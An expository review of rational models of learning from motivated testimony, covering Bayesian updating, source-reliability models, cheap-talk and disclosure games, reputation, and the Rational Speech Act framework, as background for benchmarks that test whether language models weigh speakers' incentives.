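# Learning from motivated testimony: rational models and their use as benchmarks for language models

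## Testimony, motives and Bayesian updating

People learn much of what they know from what others tell them, and the speaker often gains if the listener believes it. Suppose you want a credit card, and a close friend tells you that they have done a lot of research, that DoubleCash is the best card, and that you should definitely get it. Your friend gives you a link to the sign-up page. You then find out that the card company pays a bonus for each person someone persuades to sign up. How much should the recommendation change your opinion of the card now, and would it matter if the bonus were $1,000 rather than $10?

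Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, put this case to 77 adults in the United States and compared their answers with those of a mathematical model of an ideal listener. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, put similar cases to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and judged their answers against the same mathematical model.

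Philosophers use "testimony" to mean anything a person asserts or recommends, in or out of court, that a listener might take as evidence. Testimony is motivated when the speaker wants to influence what the listener believes or does. The motive may be decent, as when a doctor urges a patient to take a medicine.

Philosophers disagree about how broadly to define "testimony". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* includes an influential definition by C. A. J. Coady, on which a statement counts as testimony only if it is evidence for what it states and the speaker has the competence or authority to make it. Elizabeth Fricker prefers a definition that restricts neither the subject matter nor how much the speaker knows. The broader definition suits the study of motives better. You are trying to work out whether your friend's recommendation is worth anything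 as evidence, and under Coady's definition you would need to know that before you could call it testimony.

### Vigilance towards competence and motives

In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that listeners want true and relevant information, while speakers want to produce some effect in the listener and so do best to choose the words most likely to produce it, true or false. They add that telling the truth is usually easier when it would work equally well. Speakers' and listeners' interests often overlap but rarely coincide exactly, and if listeners had no way of coping with this, misinformation could cancel everything they gain from listening. Yet people talk to each other constantly, which suggests to Sperber and colleagues that listeners calibrate their trust well enough for both sides to benefit. They propose that humans have a set of mental mechanisms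 for doing this, which they call epistemic vigilance.

This is an argument from plausibility, and one could object that communication might survive simply because most speakers are honest. Sperber and colleagues agree that most communication is honest, but argue that this is partly because listeners are vigilant, which gives speakers fewer opportunities to benefit from lying.

A vigilant listener, in this sense, decides how much to believe a message based on the competence and motives of its source, and may fully believe a competent, well-motivated source. Vigilance is therefore different from general distrust. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a crowded street. We trust strangers not to walk into us, but we still monitor where they are going, and we watch more closely when somebody looks drunk or aggressive.

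Competence is how likely the speaker is to know the truth. Your friend might not understand interest rates. Motivation is the speaker's reason for talking. Your friend might understand interest rates perfectly well and want the bonus. A reliable informant must be both competent and honest, and the same person can be reliable on one occasion but not on another. Sperber and colleagues give the example of Joan, whom one can generally trust on Japanese prints, "but less so when she is selling one herself". They think motives are the larger problem. Other people are on average mistaken no more often than we are, so a listener who relied blindly on their competence would not do badly, but relying blindly on their honesty is riskier. Psychologists have nonetheless studied competence much more, as Oktar and colleagues point out.

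*Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025), a larger follow-up to the 2024 study, separates motivation into two parts. Intentions concern whom the speaker is trying to benefit: the listener, the speaker, or some mixture of the two. The incentive is what the speaker gains if the listener follows the advice. A selfish stranger who earns nothing from your choice of card has little reason to mislead you about it. Few people would worry much about a child whose mother gives them a medicine, even if the manufacturer might be paying her. The danger comes from a large incentive combined with little concern for the listener, so a listener who tracks only one of them will sometimes trust the wrong person. Wu and colleagues call the part of vigilance that deals with intentions and incentives together motivational vigilance.

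### How far a recommendation should move a listener

None of this yet gives an amount. For that we need Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that relates a belief before some piece of evidence to the belief after it. Write H for the hypothesis that the card really is better for you than the alternatives, and u for the event that your friend recommends it. P(H | u) is the probability of H given u. In its odds form the rule is:

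P(H | u) / P(not H | u) = [P(u | H) / P(u | not H)] × [P(H) / P(not H)]

The last fraction is the prior odds, meaning how likely you thought H was, relative to its opposite, before your friend spoke. The fraction on the left is the posterior odds, the same comparison afterwards. Your friend's recommendation changes the odds only through the middle fraction, the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the recommendation if the card is better divided by its probability if the card is not.

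As a made-up example, suppose you start out 50% confident that the card is better, which is odds of 1 to 1. A friend with no bonus would recommend the card with probability 0.8 if it were better and 0.2 if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the recommendation raises your odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. A bonus makes the friend more likely to recommend the card in either case, but especially when the card is poor, because the friend would probably have recommended a good card anyway.

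| Speaker | Recommends if the card is better | Recommends if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend, no bonus | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 80% |
| Friend, $100 bonus | 0.90 | 0.45 | 2 | 67% |
| Stranger, $1,000 bonus | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 50% |
| Friend who knows nothing about cards, no bonus | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 | 50% |

The stranger with the $1,000 bonus would say the same thing whether or not it were true, so their testimony gives you no evidence. People have long understood this without doing the arithmetic. In a London courtroom in 1963, Mandy Rice-Davies heard that a peer had denied having an affair with her, and she replied, "Well, he would [say that], wouldn't he?" *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021), a study of persuasion, opens with her reply. The peer would have denied the affair whether or not it had happened, so his denial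 could not help anyone tell if it had.

A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the listener's belief unchanged, so the testimony does not count against the claim. In a simulation of their model, Oktar and colleagues likewise found that a speaker's praise for an option did not change the listener's belief about it when the listener took the speaker to be purely self-interested. Someone who hears about the $1,000 and concludes that the card must be bad is drawing a conclusion that the table does not support. They might still be justified if they also think that companies pay the biggest bonuses on the cards that are hardest to sell, but then the bonus is itself evidence about the card, separate from the stranger's testimony.

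The last row of the table also has a ratio of 1, for a different reason. The ignorant friend doesn't want to mislead you but can't tell good cards from bad. You could not distinguish ignorance from greed by the recommendation alone, so it helps to ask the friend how they compared the cards and to ask the stranger about who is paying them.

A friend's silence is also evidence, and it is stronger evidence when the friend would earn a bonus for a recommendation. Suppose the subject of cards comes up and the friend with the $100 bonus does not recommend DoubleCash. On the numbers above, that happens with probability 0.10 if the card is better and 0.55 if it is not, so your belief that the card is better falls from 50% to about 15%. If the friend with no bonus stays silent, it falls only to 20%. The drop is larger with the bonus because something is probably wrong with the card if even a friend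 who would be paid to recommend it does not.

In practice, the listener doesn't know the two probabilities. You have probably never watched this friend recommend dozens of cards, some good and some bad, with and without a bonus. The model by Oktar and colleagues, which later work uses as a rational standard, derives the probabilities from assumptions about what the speaker gains and how much the speaker cares about the listener.

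### Trust by default and trust for reasons

Philosophers have argued for nearly three centuries about what justifies a listener in believing a speaker. Hume, in *Of Miracles*, held that we believe witnesses only because experience has shown us that reports usually match the facts, and that we rightly grow suspicious when witnesses "have an interest in what they affirm". Elizabeth Fricker defends a related modern view, on which an adult hearer needs positive reasons to think that this speaker is reliable on this occasion. Otherwise, she argues, we would be entitled to believe any anonymous blogger whom we had no particular reason to doubt. Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid thought that God had given people a disposition to tell the truth and a matching disposition to believe what they hear, and that we are entitled to rely on both. Coady likewise holds that a hearer may believe a speaker unless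 there is some reason not to. He questions how anyone could gather the evidence that the opposing view requires, since checking one person's word usually means taking another's, and nobody has time to verify history and medicine in person. Much of this objection does not apply to Fricker's view, which requires a check on one speaker instead of on testimony in general. However, her view is hard to reconcile with the case of a visitor to a foreign city who asks a passer-by for directions and seems justified in following them. Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, observes that most philosophers on both sides consider testimony an important source of knowledge and disagree about how and when it works.

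Bayes' rule does not settle this dispute, because it specifies how a listener should get from a prior and a likelihood ratio to a new belief, but not what justifies those inputs. A follower of Reid can start with a high probability that speakers are honest and hold that it needs no defence, while a follower of Hume can do the same calculation but insist that the starting probability come from experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several Bayesian accounts of how a hearer might acquire positive reasons to trust a speaker. These help Hume's side, but the theorem does not require a hearer to have such reasons. The dispute matters less for motivated testimony, because defenders of default trust accept that a reason for doubt, such as knowing about a speaker's $1,000 bonus, can override the default.

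A third position, the assurance view, fits the Bayesian picture less well. It holds that a friend who tells you something gives you their word, and that this guarantee, rather than any evidence, at least partly justifies your belief. The formula doesn't represent guarantees. It treats the friend's words like any other event that is more or less probable depending on the facts. One well-known objection to the assurance view concerns an eavesdropper who overhears the friend and knows everything about the friend that you know. The friend gave the eavesdropper no assurance, but it is hard to see why the eavesdropper's belief should be any less justified than yours.

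### Norms, descriptions and the testing of language models

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues thought that people do trust by default, which is a separate question from whether they may. Their participants read invented facts about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that the statement was true or false. Participants who were distracted during the signal later tended to remember false statements as true, as though people believe first and correct afterwards. Sperber and colleagues doubt that this shows much, because the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. They cite a similar experiment by Hasson, Simmons and Todorov, which found no automatic belief in statements whose falsehood would matter to a reader, such as that Patrick is a good father. A recommendation that may cost you money is surely closer to this second kind of statement,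 because you would care whether it was false.

A normative model specifies what a reasoner should conclude, and a descriptive model predicts what people do conclude. The same equation can serve as either, but a mismatch between the equation and a person's judgment means something different in each case. Suppose the friend with the $100 bonus moves a listener from 50% to 80%, where the table gives 67%. The table is then wrong as a description of that listener. If the model is used as a norm, the listener has made a mistake, unless they started with different beliefs about the friend, in which case 67% was never the right answer for them. Wu and colleagues use the model of advice as a normative benchmark. It may also describe people well. According to the review of research in *Under the Influence* (2026), a paper on vigilance in language models, a Bayesian model of this type gives the best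 available account of how people treat advice.

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Developers first train it on a very large amount of text and then, usually, on people's judgements of which answers are better. The text that a user or experimenter gives the model is called the prompt. An experimenter can put the credit-card story in the prompt, much as a human participant would read it, and ask for the same rating. Chain of thought is reasoning that the model writes out before its answer. In one experiment, Wu and colleagues allowed 10 tokens for a direct answer and 750 for an answer with chain of thought. A reasoning model is a language model trained to reason at length before answering, even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. Wu and colleagues had reason to suspect that language models might be poor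 at vigilance, because their training rewards following instructions and satisfying users but doesn't necessarily reward keeping track of who stands to gain.

Researchers mostly compare a model's ratings with the benchmark using Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line when plotted against each other. An r of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line, 0 means there is no straight-line relation, and −1 means they lie exactly on a falling line. In Wu and colleagues' tests, r ranged from below 0.2 to above 0.9. Ratings can have a high r and still be far from the benchmark. In the first three rows of the table, the right answers are 80, 67 and 50. A listener who answers 95, 82 and 65 is too trusting every time, and one who answers 63, 61.7 and 60 hardly reacts to the bonuses, yet both have an r of exactly 1.

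## Theory: unreliable witnesses and interested speakers

To apply Bayes' rule to testimony, a listener needs to know how likely the speaker was to make the claim if it is true, and how likely if it is false. Listeners rarely know these probabilities, and philosophers and economists derive them in different ways. Philosophers treat the source's reliability as a second unknown, and use the testimony to infer both the reliability and whether the claim is true. Economists start from the speaker's goals, and work out what a speaker with those goals would say to a listener who knows them.

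### Inferring the claim and the witness together

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published the simplest model of this type in 2003. A source in their model is either truthful or unreliable, and the listener doesn't know which. A truthful source always affirms the claim if it is true and denies it if it is false. An unreliable source answers at random, saying yes with a fixed probability whether or not the claim is true. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) points out that real people do not produce testimony at random. The randomness stands in for the listener's ignorance of how an unreliable source arrives at an answer.

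Suppose you ask an acquaintance whether the DoubleCash card charges no interest for three years, and they say yes. Beforehand, you thought there was a 10% chance that this was true. You also think there is a 50% chance that the acquaintance is truthful, and that otherwise they guess, saying yes half the time whether or not the claim is true. Imagine 1,000 such situations. The claim is true in 100 of them, where the 50 truthful acquaintances all say yes and 25 of the 50 guessers do. It is false in the other 900, where the 450 truthful acquaintances all say no and 225 of the 450 guessers say yes. That makes 300 yeses. The claim is true in 75 of them, or 25%, and the acquaintance is truthful in 50, or 17%.

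So one sentence has more than doubled your belief in the claim and cut your trust in the speaker by two-thirds. This makes sense because most of the yeses come from guessers talking about cards that do charge interest.

Now a second acquaintance, who has never met the first, tells you the same thing. If the claim is true, each of them says yes with probability 0.75, so both do in about 56 of the 100 situations. If it is false, each says yes with probability 0.25, so both do in about 56 of the 900. The two cases are now equally likely, so your belief rises to 50%. Your trust in each acquaintance recovers to 33%.

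| Independent sources who have said yes | Belief in the claim | Trust in each source |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 25% | 17% |
| 2 | 50% | 33% |
| 3 | 75% | 50% |
| 4 | 90% | 60% |

Once a fourth acquaintance has told you the same thing as the other three, you trust each of them more than you did before any of them spoke, because people who were guessing would be unlikely to all give the same answer.

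In general, let p be the prior probability of the claim, r the prior probability that the source is truthful, and g the probability that a guesser says yes. Then:

P(claim is true | yes) = p[r + (1 − r)g] / [pr + (1 − r)g]

P(source is truthful | yes) = pr / [pr + (1 − r)g]

The second line implies that a yes raises your trust in the source if p is greater than g and lowers it if p is less than g. In the example, p was 0.1 and g was 0.5, so your trust fell.

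The interest rate on a card has nothing to do with whether your acquaintance is truthful, but once the acquaintance answers, your beliefs about the two become linked. If you then learned that the acquaintance had only been guessing, the guess would be enough to explain the yes, and your belief in the claim would drop from 25% back to 10%. Statisticians use the term "explaining away" for cases like this, where finding one cause of an event makes the other possible causes less likely. Similarly, a bonus for recommending a card can explain the recommendation, which makes it weaker evidence for the claim.

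In this model, g comes closest to representing a motive. If unreliable acquaintances say yes 90% of the time, perhaps because somebody pays them to, the first report raises your belief only to 19%. Motives can also violate the independence that the table assumes. If both acquaintances work for the card company, so that either both are truthful or both say yes regardless, the first report raises your belief from 10% to 18% and the second adds nothing.

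Erik Olsson's model of 2011 allows for a wider range of sources. Instead of choosing between truthful and random, the listener spreads their trust over every degree of reliability from 1 (always right) through 0.5 (no better than chance) to 0 (always wrong). The average of this spread, M, does the work in updating the claim:

P(claim is true | yes) = Mp / [Mp + (1 − M)(1 − p)]

If M is 0.5, the report doesn't change the listener's belief in the claim, and if M is below 0.5, a yes counts against the claim. The listener then updates the spread, giving more weight to high reliability if the report agreed with what they already believed and less if it did not. For a listener who leans towards trust, with M at 0.67 (a beta distribution with parameters 2 and 1), the acquaintance's report raises belief in the interest-free card from 10% to 18% and lowers M to 0.55.

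People seem to reason roughly this way. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch found that when a source affirmed an unlikely claim, participants revised their opinion of the source much as Bovens and Hartmann's model predicts. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, studied how source and message each affect how people judge the other. Merdes and colleagues read the results as evidence that lay people do something like this joint updating, at least in simple scenarios, and as tentative evidence that people sometimes treat a source as worse than random.

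### Knowledge and intent

A source who is wrong every time is unlikely to be merely ignorant, because an ignorant person would sometimes be right by luck. They probably know the truth and want to hide it. Shafto, Eaves and colleagues (2012), in *Epistemic trust*, therefore split reliability into knowledge and intent. They were modelling how young children learn words from other people. When an informant gives an object the label ℓ, the child infers the true label s, whether the informant is knowledgeable (k), and whether the informant is helpful or deceptive (h), all at once:

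P(s, k, h | ℓ) ∝ P(ℓ | s, k, h) P(s) P(k) P(h)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The middle term is the probability that such an informant would give this label, and the model works it out in two steps. First the informant forms a belief, which is the true label if the informant is knowledgeable and a label picked at random if the informant is ignorant. Then the informant chooses what to say. A helpful informant favours the label most likely to make the child share that belief, and a deceptive informant favours the labels least likely to. The child cannot see what the informant believes, so the child averages over the possible beliefs.

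If the child already knows that the object is a ball, the label is informative only about the person. In one of the experiments that Shafto and colleagues modelled, preschoolers preferred to ask their own teacher rather than a stranger about a new object, but switched to the stranger after hearing the teacher misname familiar objects. In another, children sided with the majority when several informants disagreed about a label. The model gives the same result, for the same reason that the second acquaintance counted for so much. Unless they had colluded, ignorant or deceptive informants would rarely converge on one answer.

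Olivier Mascaro and Dan Sperber ran the experiment that bears most closely on motives. Children watched a puppet look under two cups, one of which hid a piece of candy, so they knew that the puppet knew where the candy was. The experimenter then warned them that the puppet always lied, and the puppet pointed to a cup. Four-year-olds chose the other cup about 77% of the time, although without the warning they had all followed the puppet. Three-year-olds kept following the puppet despite the warning.

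Shafto and colleagues reproduced the four-year-olds' choices across four sets of experiments, with a correlation of 0.82, by assuming that children start out thinking an informant is 60% likely to be helpful and equally likely to be knowledgeable. They set some of the inputs by hand, such as a low prior on the lying puppet's helpfulness, so the fit is only partly a prediction. Models that included only knowledge or only intent could not match the results. To fit the three-year-olds' choices, Shafto and colleagues had to raise the default expectation of helpfulness to 90% and make it harder to shift. On this account, younger children can reason well about informants but are so sure that people mean to help that one warning doesn't change their minds. Shafto and colleagues acknowledge that the three-year-olds may also simply not have known what "liar" means. In a later study of a much wider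 age range, Eaves and Shafto (2017) again found that reasoning about intent develops with age, with no appreciable change in reasoning about knowledge.

The lying puppet knows where the candy is and has only two cups to point at, so its lies reveal the location. With four cups, a lie would rule out only one. A speaker who really wanted to mislead listeners would sometimes tell the truth. Shafto and colleagues leave that kind of deception to future work.

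### Judging sources by what you already believe

All of these models let a listener trust a source less for disagreeing with them. Merdes and colleagues give the example of Anna, who believes that childhood vaccination doesn't cause autism and sees a remote acquaintance claim on social media that it does. It seems reasonable for her to trust the acquaintance a little less and, if she had thought highly of them, to become a little less sure of her own belief. But if Anna had started out believing that vaccines do cause autism, the same rule would have her lower her trust in every doctor who told her otherwise. Each doctor would then have less power to correct her, so her initial error could persist despite the evidence against it.

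Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, used simulations to test how well this kind of updating works. Each simulated listener heard ten reports from one source, whose true reliability ranged from 0 to 1. Some listeners revised their trust after each report in the way Olsson proposed, while others kept it fixed at about two-thirds. When both began with no opinion about the claim, those who revised their trust ended up hardly more accurate than those who did not. Merdes and colleagues later added listeners who followed Bovens and Hartmann, with almost identical results. None of the listeners could recognise a source that always lied. Having started with mild trust, they believed the first few lies and then took further lies as confirmation.

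An accurate prior made Olsson's listeners better at spotting liars. But when the prior was close to 0 or 1, they virtually ignored the source, and if the source was reliable, they did worse than the listeners with fixed trust.

A group of such listeners does not necessarily come to agree, either. In *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, Henderson and Gebharter show that two Bayesians can move further apart after seeing the same evidence merely because they began with different opinions of its sources, even if neither lets their view of the claim affect how they treat the evidence.

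Defenders of the models have a good reply to part of this criticism. After each report, the simulations carried forward the listener's new belief and new level of trust as if the two were unrelated, even though the report had linked them. A full Bayesian calculation considers all the reports together. The table below uses the acquaintance and starting numbers from the first example. The acquaintance repeats the claim about the card, and a guesser tosses a new coin each time.

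| Yeses from the same source | Full calculation: belief / trust | Shortcut: belief / trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% / 17% | 25% / 17% |
| 2 | 36% / 29% | 32% / 9% |
| 10 | 99% / 99% | 47% / 2% |

A source guessing at random would say yes ten times in a row less than once in a thousand tries, so a listener who does the full calculation ends up nearly certain that the source is truthful. A listener who takes the shortcut has almost completely dismissed the source by then, and so gives the last few reports almost no weight. Bayes' rule does not require entrenchment this strong, which results from an error introduced by the shortcut.

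Merdes and colleagues accept that the full calculation is correct, but doubt that it solves the models' problems, because nobody can plan for every report a source might make, and going back over all the earlier reports each time is unrealistic. They also argue that if the final answer depends only on the initial trust and the complete set of reports, then revising trust along the way is redundant. This seems a little harsh, since the revised trust would still matter when the same source talked about something else. Their main conclusion is more convincing. They argue that listeners can estimate a source's reliability properly if they can check its past claims against what actually happened, as the makers of pregnancy tests do, but have no dependable way of doing so if they can check those claims only against their own opinions.

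The ten yeses are also much weaker evidence if the acquaintance has a motive. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would almost certainly have said no at least once, but someone on commission would say yes every time, whether or not it was true.

### Cheap talk

Economists began with speakers who have a stake in what the listener does. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) asked how much an informed speaker can tell a listener when the two want somewhat different things and talk is "cheap", meaning that the speaker's gain depends on the facts and on what the listener does, but not on the words used. Costly signals are a separate matter. Sobel (2013), in *Giving and Receiving Advice*, mentions workers who might pay for an unproductive education to convince an employer of something.

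Suppose an adviser knows t, the share of your savings that would be best for you to put into a fund. You know only that t is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The adviser earns a commission and would like you to invest a bit more, t + b, where b is the bias. If you invest x, your loss is the squared distance between x and t, and the adviser's is the squared distance between x and t + b. This is the leading example in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture notes (Sobel, 2007).

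You can't rely on the adviser to report t exactly. If b is 0.1, t is 0.4 and you believe whatever you hear, the adviser will say 0.5. If you know this and subtract 0.1 from every figure, the adviser will say 0.6. The adviser can offset any such correction, but a vaguer message can still be credible. For example, the adviser could say "low" if t is below some cut-off c and "high" if it is above. To minimise your expected squared loss, you invest the average value of t given what you heard, which is c/2 after "low" and (1 + c)/2 after "high".

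The cut-off has to be where the adviser is indifferent between the two messages. Anywhere else, an adviser near the line would do better by sending the other message, and the arrangement would fall apart. When t is exactly c, the adviser would like you to invest c + b, so this figure must lie halfway between your two responses:

c + b = ½ [c/2 + (1 + c)/2] = c/2 + 1/4

c = 1/2 − 2b

With a bias of 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3. You invest 0.15 if you hear "low" and 0.65 if you hear "high". An adviser who knows that t is 0.3 would like you to invest 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both. The adviser prefers to say "low" when t is below the cut-off and "high" when it is above, so they have no reason to lie. You have no reason to respond differently either. Economists call this an equilibrium, because neither side can do better by changing only their own behaviour.

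Because of the adviser's bias, "high" now covers 70% of the range, which makes it much vaguer than "low". As the bias grows, the cut-off moves towards zero, reaching it when the bias is 0.25. With a bias that large or larger, the adviser would always say "high", so you learn nothing from it, ignore it and invest 0.5.

A smaller bias allows more than two messages. The same indifference condition, applied at each boundary, makes every interval wider than the one below it by 4b. With a bias of 0.1, three intervals cannot fit between 0 and 1, because each would have to be 0.4 wider than the one below it. The speaker can use up to three messages when the bias is 0.05, and up to seven when it is 0.01. Crawford and Sobel proved that, under quite general assumptions, the speaker in every equilibrium reveals only which interval the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected mistakes in the proof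 in a *Corrigendum* to the paper, but the theorem still holds.

The two messages reduce your average squared loss from 0.083 to 0.031. The adviser's average loss is always your loss plus b², so the adviser also gains when you learn more, and would gain most if they could commit to telling you t exactly. A speaker's bias therefore hurts the speaker too, because listeners have good reason not to take precise statements at face value.

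Sobel notes that a speaker can convey information by cheap talk only if they want the listener to do different things in different circumstances, however sophisticated the listener is. The stranger with the $1,000 bonus always wants you to sign up, so they tell you nothing. Sobel says the theory therefore rules out cheap talk about quality. The investment adviser can be informative because even they don't want you to put everything into the fund when t is 0.1.

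The theory also seldom gives a single answer. There is always an equilibrium in which the adviser babbles and you ignore it. Neither of you can do better by changing your behavior alone, since the adviser gains nothing by choosing words carefully if you aren't listening. Sobel discusses a condition that would rule out babbling here, which is that the adviser facing the lowest possible t should not wish that you knew the truth. If t is 0 and the bias is 0.1, the adviser wants you to invest 0.1. Under babbling you invest 0.5, so the adviser would rather you knew the truth and invested 0. In the two-message equilibrium you invest 0.15, which the adviser prefers to 0, so that equilibrium meets the condition. Sobel also describes variants by Ying Chen and Navin Kartik that select the same equilibrium. In Chen's, some speakers always tell the truth and some listeners always believe them. In Kartik's,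 lying makes speakers slightly worse off. These assumptions about people are plausible, but they are additions to the game, and without them the theory leaves open whether anyone communicates at all.

### Silence and proof

Sometimes a speaker can prove what they say. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the theory of such cases to two 1981 papers, one by Sanford Grossman and one by Paul Milgrom, in which speakers can withhold information but cannot lie. Surprisingly, withholding information should not help these speakers.

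Suppose used cars have inspection scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each dealer knows their car's score and can either show you the certificate or withhold it. If you at first assume that a car with no certificate is average, you will offer a price that suits a score of 50. Every dealer whose car scored above 50 will then show the certificate to get a better price. The cars without certificates now average 25, so you lower your offer, and dealers with scores between 25 and 50 show theirs. The average of the rest drops to 12.5, and this continues until only a dealer with the worst possible car has nothing to gain by showing the certificate. Economists call this unraveling. You end up taking a missing certificate to mean the worst possible score, and you learn every car's score even though disclosure is voluntary.

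Sobel shows that if speakers want you to aim high and each can prove that the truth is at least as high as it is, disclosure unravels from the top until every speaker reveals the truth. Being able to prove only that the truth is no higher than it is would not help, because these speakers rarely mind if you overestimate.

The argument depends on the listener knowing that the certificate exists and that the dealer could show it at no cost. If some cars were never inspected, a silent dealer might have nothing to hide, so many dealers with bad results can stay silent and pass for dealers with no certificate. The listener also has to follow every step of the reasoning, and experiments and market data suggest that many people stop early.

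### Reputation

Proof is often unavailable, but a speaker who will need the listener again has another reason to be honest. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) analyses a listener who must decide whether to trust a speaker whose motives they do not know. The listener can judge reliability only from the speaker's conduct, so the speaker gains by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information to build credibility. This can sustain a long relationship without a contract. The theory also describes when a speaker gains more by exploiting that credibility to deceive the listener.

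As a rough example, suppose a friend earns $50 a month from recommending good products to you and expects to do so for another year. If they recommended a bad one, you would stop listening and they would lose $600. If they cared only about money, they would turn down a $300 bonus for recommending a bad product but accept a $1,000 one. Until they accepted it, their record would look the same as if they cared about you.

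This limits what a listener can learn from a track record. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, ten correct reports are strong evidence that a source is truthful, because a source that answered at random would have made mistakes. But a selfish speaker with a reputation to protect would also have reported correctly. If caring and selfish speakers would both have been honest about small things, that honesty has a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence of caring, and should reassure the listener very little when a large bonus is at stake. The track record does still show that the speaker knows the subject.

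Reputation also bears on why testimony is as reliable as it is. *The Evolution of Testimony* (2013) draws on research into lie detection and animal signals to argue that testimony is reliable mainly because speakers are honest. It is a reply to Sperber and colleagues, who argue that listeners' vigilance keeps communication honest. Sobel's theory suggests that the two explanations are hard to separate when speakers' motives are uncertain, because a selfish speaker who fears losing the listener rarely betrays them, which leaves the listener little to detect.

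### What the two approaches leave out

The models of unreliable witnesses have no account of incentives. A listener who uses Bovens and Hartmann's formulas can represent a paid acquaintance by raising g or lowering r, but nothing in the model determines by how much, or whether a $1,000 bonus should matter more than a $10 one. Shafto and colleagues come closer because their informants choose their words for a purpose, but that purpose is to make the listener right or wrong. Salespeople want you to buy, and hardly any of them want you to be wrong. The difference matters because a recommendation from someone who wants you to choose badly is evidence against the product, while one from someone who wants only the commission is no evidence either way.

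Game theory puts incentives at the centre, but it assumes a great deal about both parties. In the two-message equilibrium, you know that the adviser's bias is exactly 0.1, the adviser knows that you know it, and you have both settled on the same one of several possible equilibria. Sobel's theory of credibility relaxes the first assumption by making motives uncertain, but both sides still play an equilibrium. Someone hearing about a credit card from a neighbour doesn't know how much the neighbour cares about them, and often doesn't know what the neighbour stands to gain. Words in a cheap-talk game also get their meaning only from the equilibrium. "High" could mean low if both sides understood it that way, but a neighbour who calls a card "the best" is relying on the ordinary English meaning of the words.

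Oktar and colleagues add that formal work on language has tended to treat speakers and listeners either as fully cooperative, as in standard models of how listeners interpret speakers, or as pure adversaries, as in models of deception. Most advice comes from people somewhere in between, and the rational vigilance model assumes this kind of speaker.

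## Theory: a rational model of advice from a partly selfish speaker

The rational vigilance model began as a theory of how people understand language, in which the speaker wants the listener to believe the truth. Later researchers changed the speaker's goal to getting the listener to act well. Oktar and colleagues then added the speaker's own interests to that goal.

### Working out what a speaker meant

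The original theory is the Rational Speech Act (RSA) framework, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) explains it with a simple game. A table holds a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. A speaker wants you to pick out one of them, but can only say "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". The speaker says "blue", and you have to work out which object they mean.

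A literal listener, who takes every statement at face value, gives the two blue objects a 50% chance each on hearing "blue". If a speaker talking to this listener means the blue circle, "circle" is certain to work and "blue" works half the time, so they are twice as likely to say "circle" and they say "blue" with probability 1/3. If they mean the blue square, "blue" and "square" each work half the time, so they say "blue" with probability 1/2. A pragmatic listener, who knows that the speaker chooses words this way, compares 1/2 with 1/3 and gives the square a 60% chance, because a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle".

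In symbols, let w be the state of the world and u the utterance:

Literal listener: P_L0(w | u) ∝ [u is true in w] × P(w)

Speaker: P_S(u | w) ∝ exp{β_S × U(u, w)}, where U(u, w) = log P_L0(w | u) − cost(u)

Pragmatic listener: P_L1(w | u) ∝ P_S(u | w) × P(w)

The square bracket equals 1 if the utterance is true and 0 if it is false. U is the utility of the utterance, or how well it serves the speaker's goal, and the cost term is larger for long or difficult expressions. The speaker's line is a softmax rule, which makes better utterances more likely without making the best one certain. *The Rational Speech Act Framework* (Degen, 2023) explains that a speaker with a β_S of 0 talks at random, and one with an infinite β_S always chooses the best utterance. The game above used a β_S of 1. Raising it to 4 would make you 89% sure that the speaker meant the square, because a more careful speaker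 would hardly ever say "blue" when they meant the circle.

The prior P(w) also matters. If you thought beforehand that the speaker was twice as likely to mention the blue circle as the blue square, then after hearing "blue" you would still think they probably meant the circle (57%).

Degen notes that researchers usually treat the literal listener as a "dummy" component and don't claim that such people exist. The calculation has to start somewhere, and the ordinary meanings of words are a natural place.

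This speaker never knowingly says anything false. A false statement would make the literal listener assign zero probability to the truth, and the speaker's utility, which depends on the logarithm of that probability, would be minus infinity. You can misunderstand such a speaker, but you have no reason to be vigilant about their motives.

### Speakers who want listeners to act well

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021), in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, imagine a friend who is about to step into a busy street. You have time to say one thing. Telling them about a passing cloud could be as informative as telling them about an oncoming car, but only the car matters to what they do next. So Sumers and colleagues describe a speaker who thinks about the listener's decision. The listener works out how much reward to expect from each action a, given what the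 speaker said, and usually takes the action that looks best:

R_L(a, u) = Σ_w R(a, w) × P_L0(w | u)

π_L(a | u) ∝ exp{β_L × R_L(a, u)}

R(a, w) is what the action is really worth when the world is in state w, and π_L is the listener's policy, which gives the probability of each action. The speaker prefers utterances that lead to high rewards:

U(u, w) = Σ_a π_L(a | u) × R(a, w)

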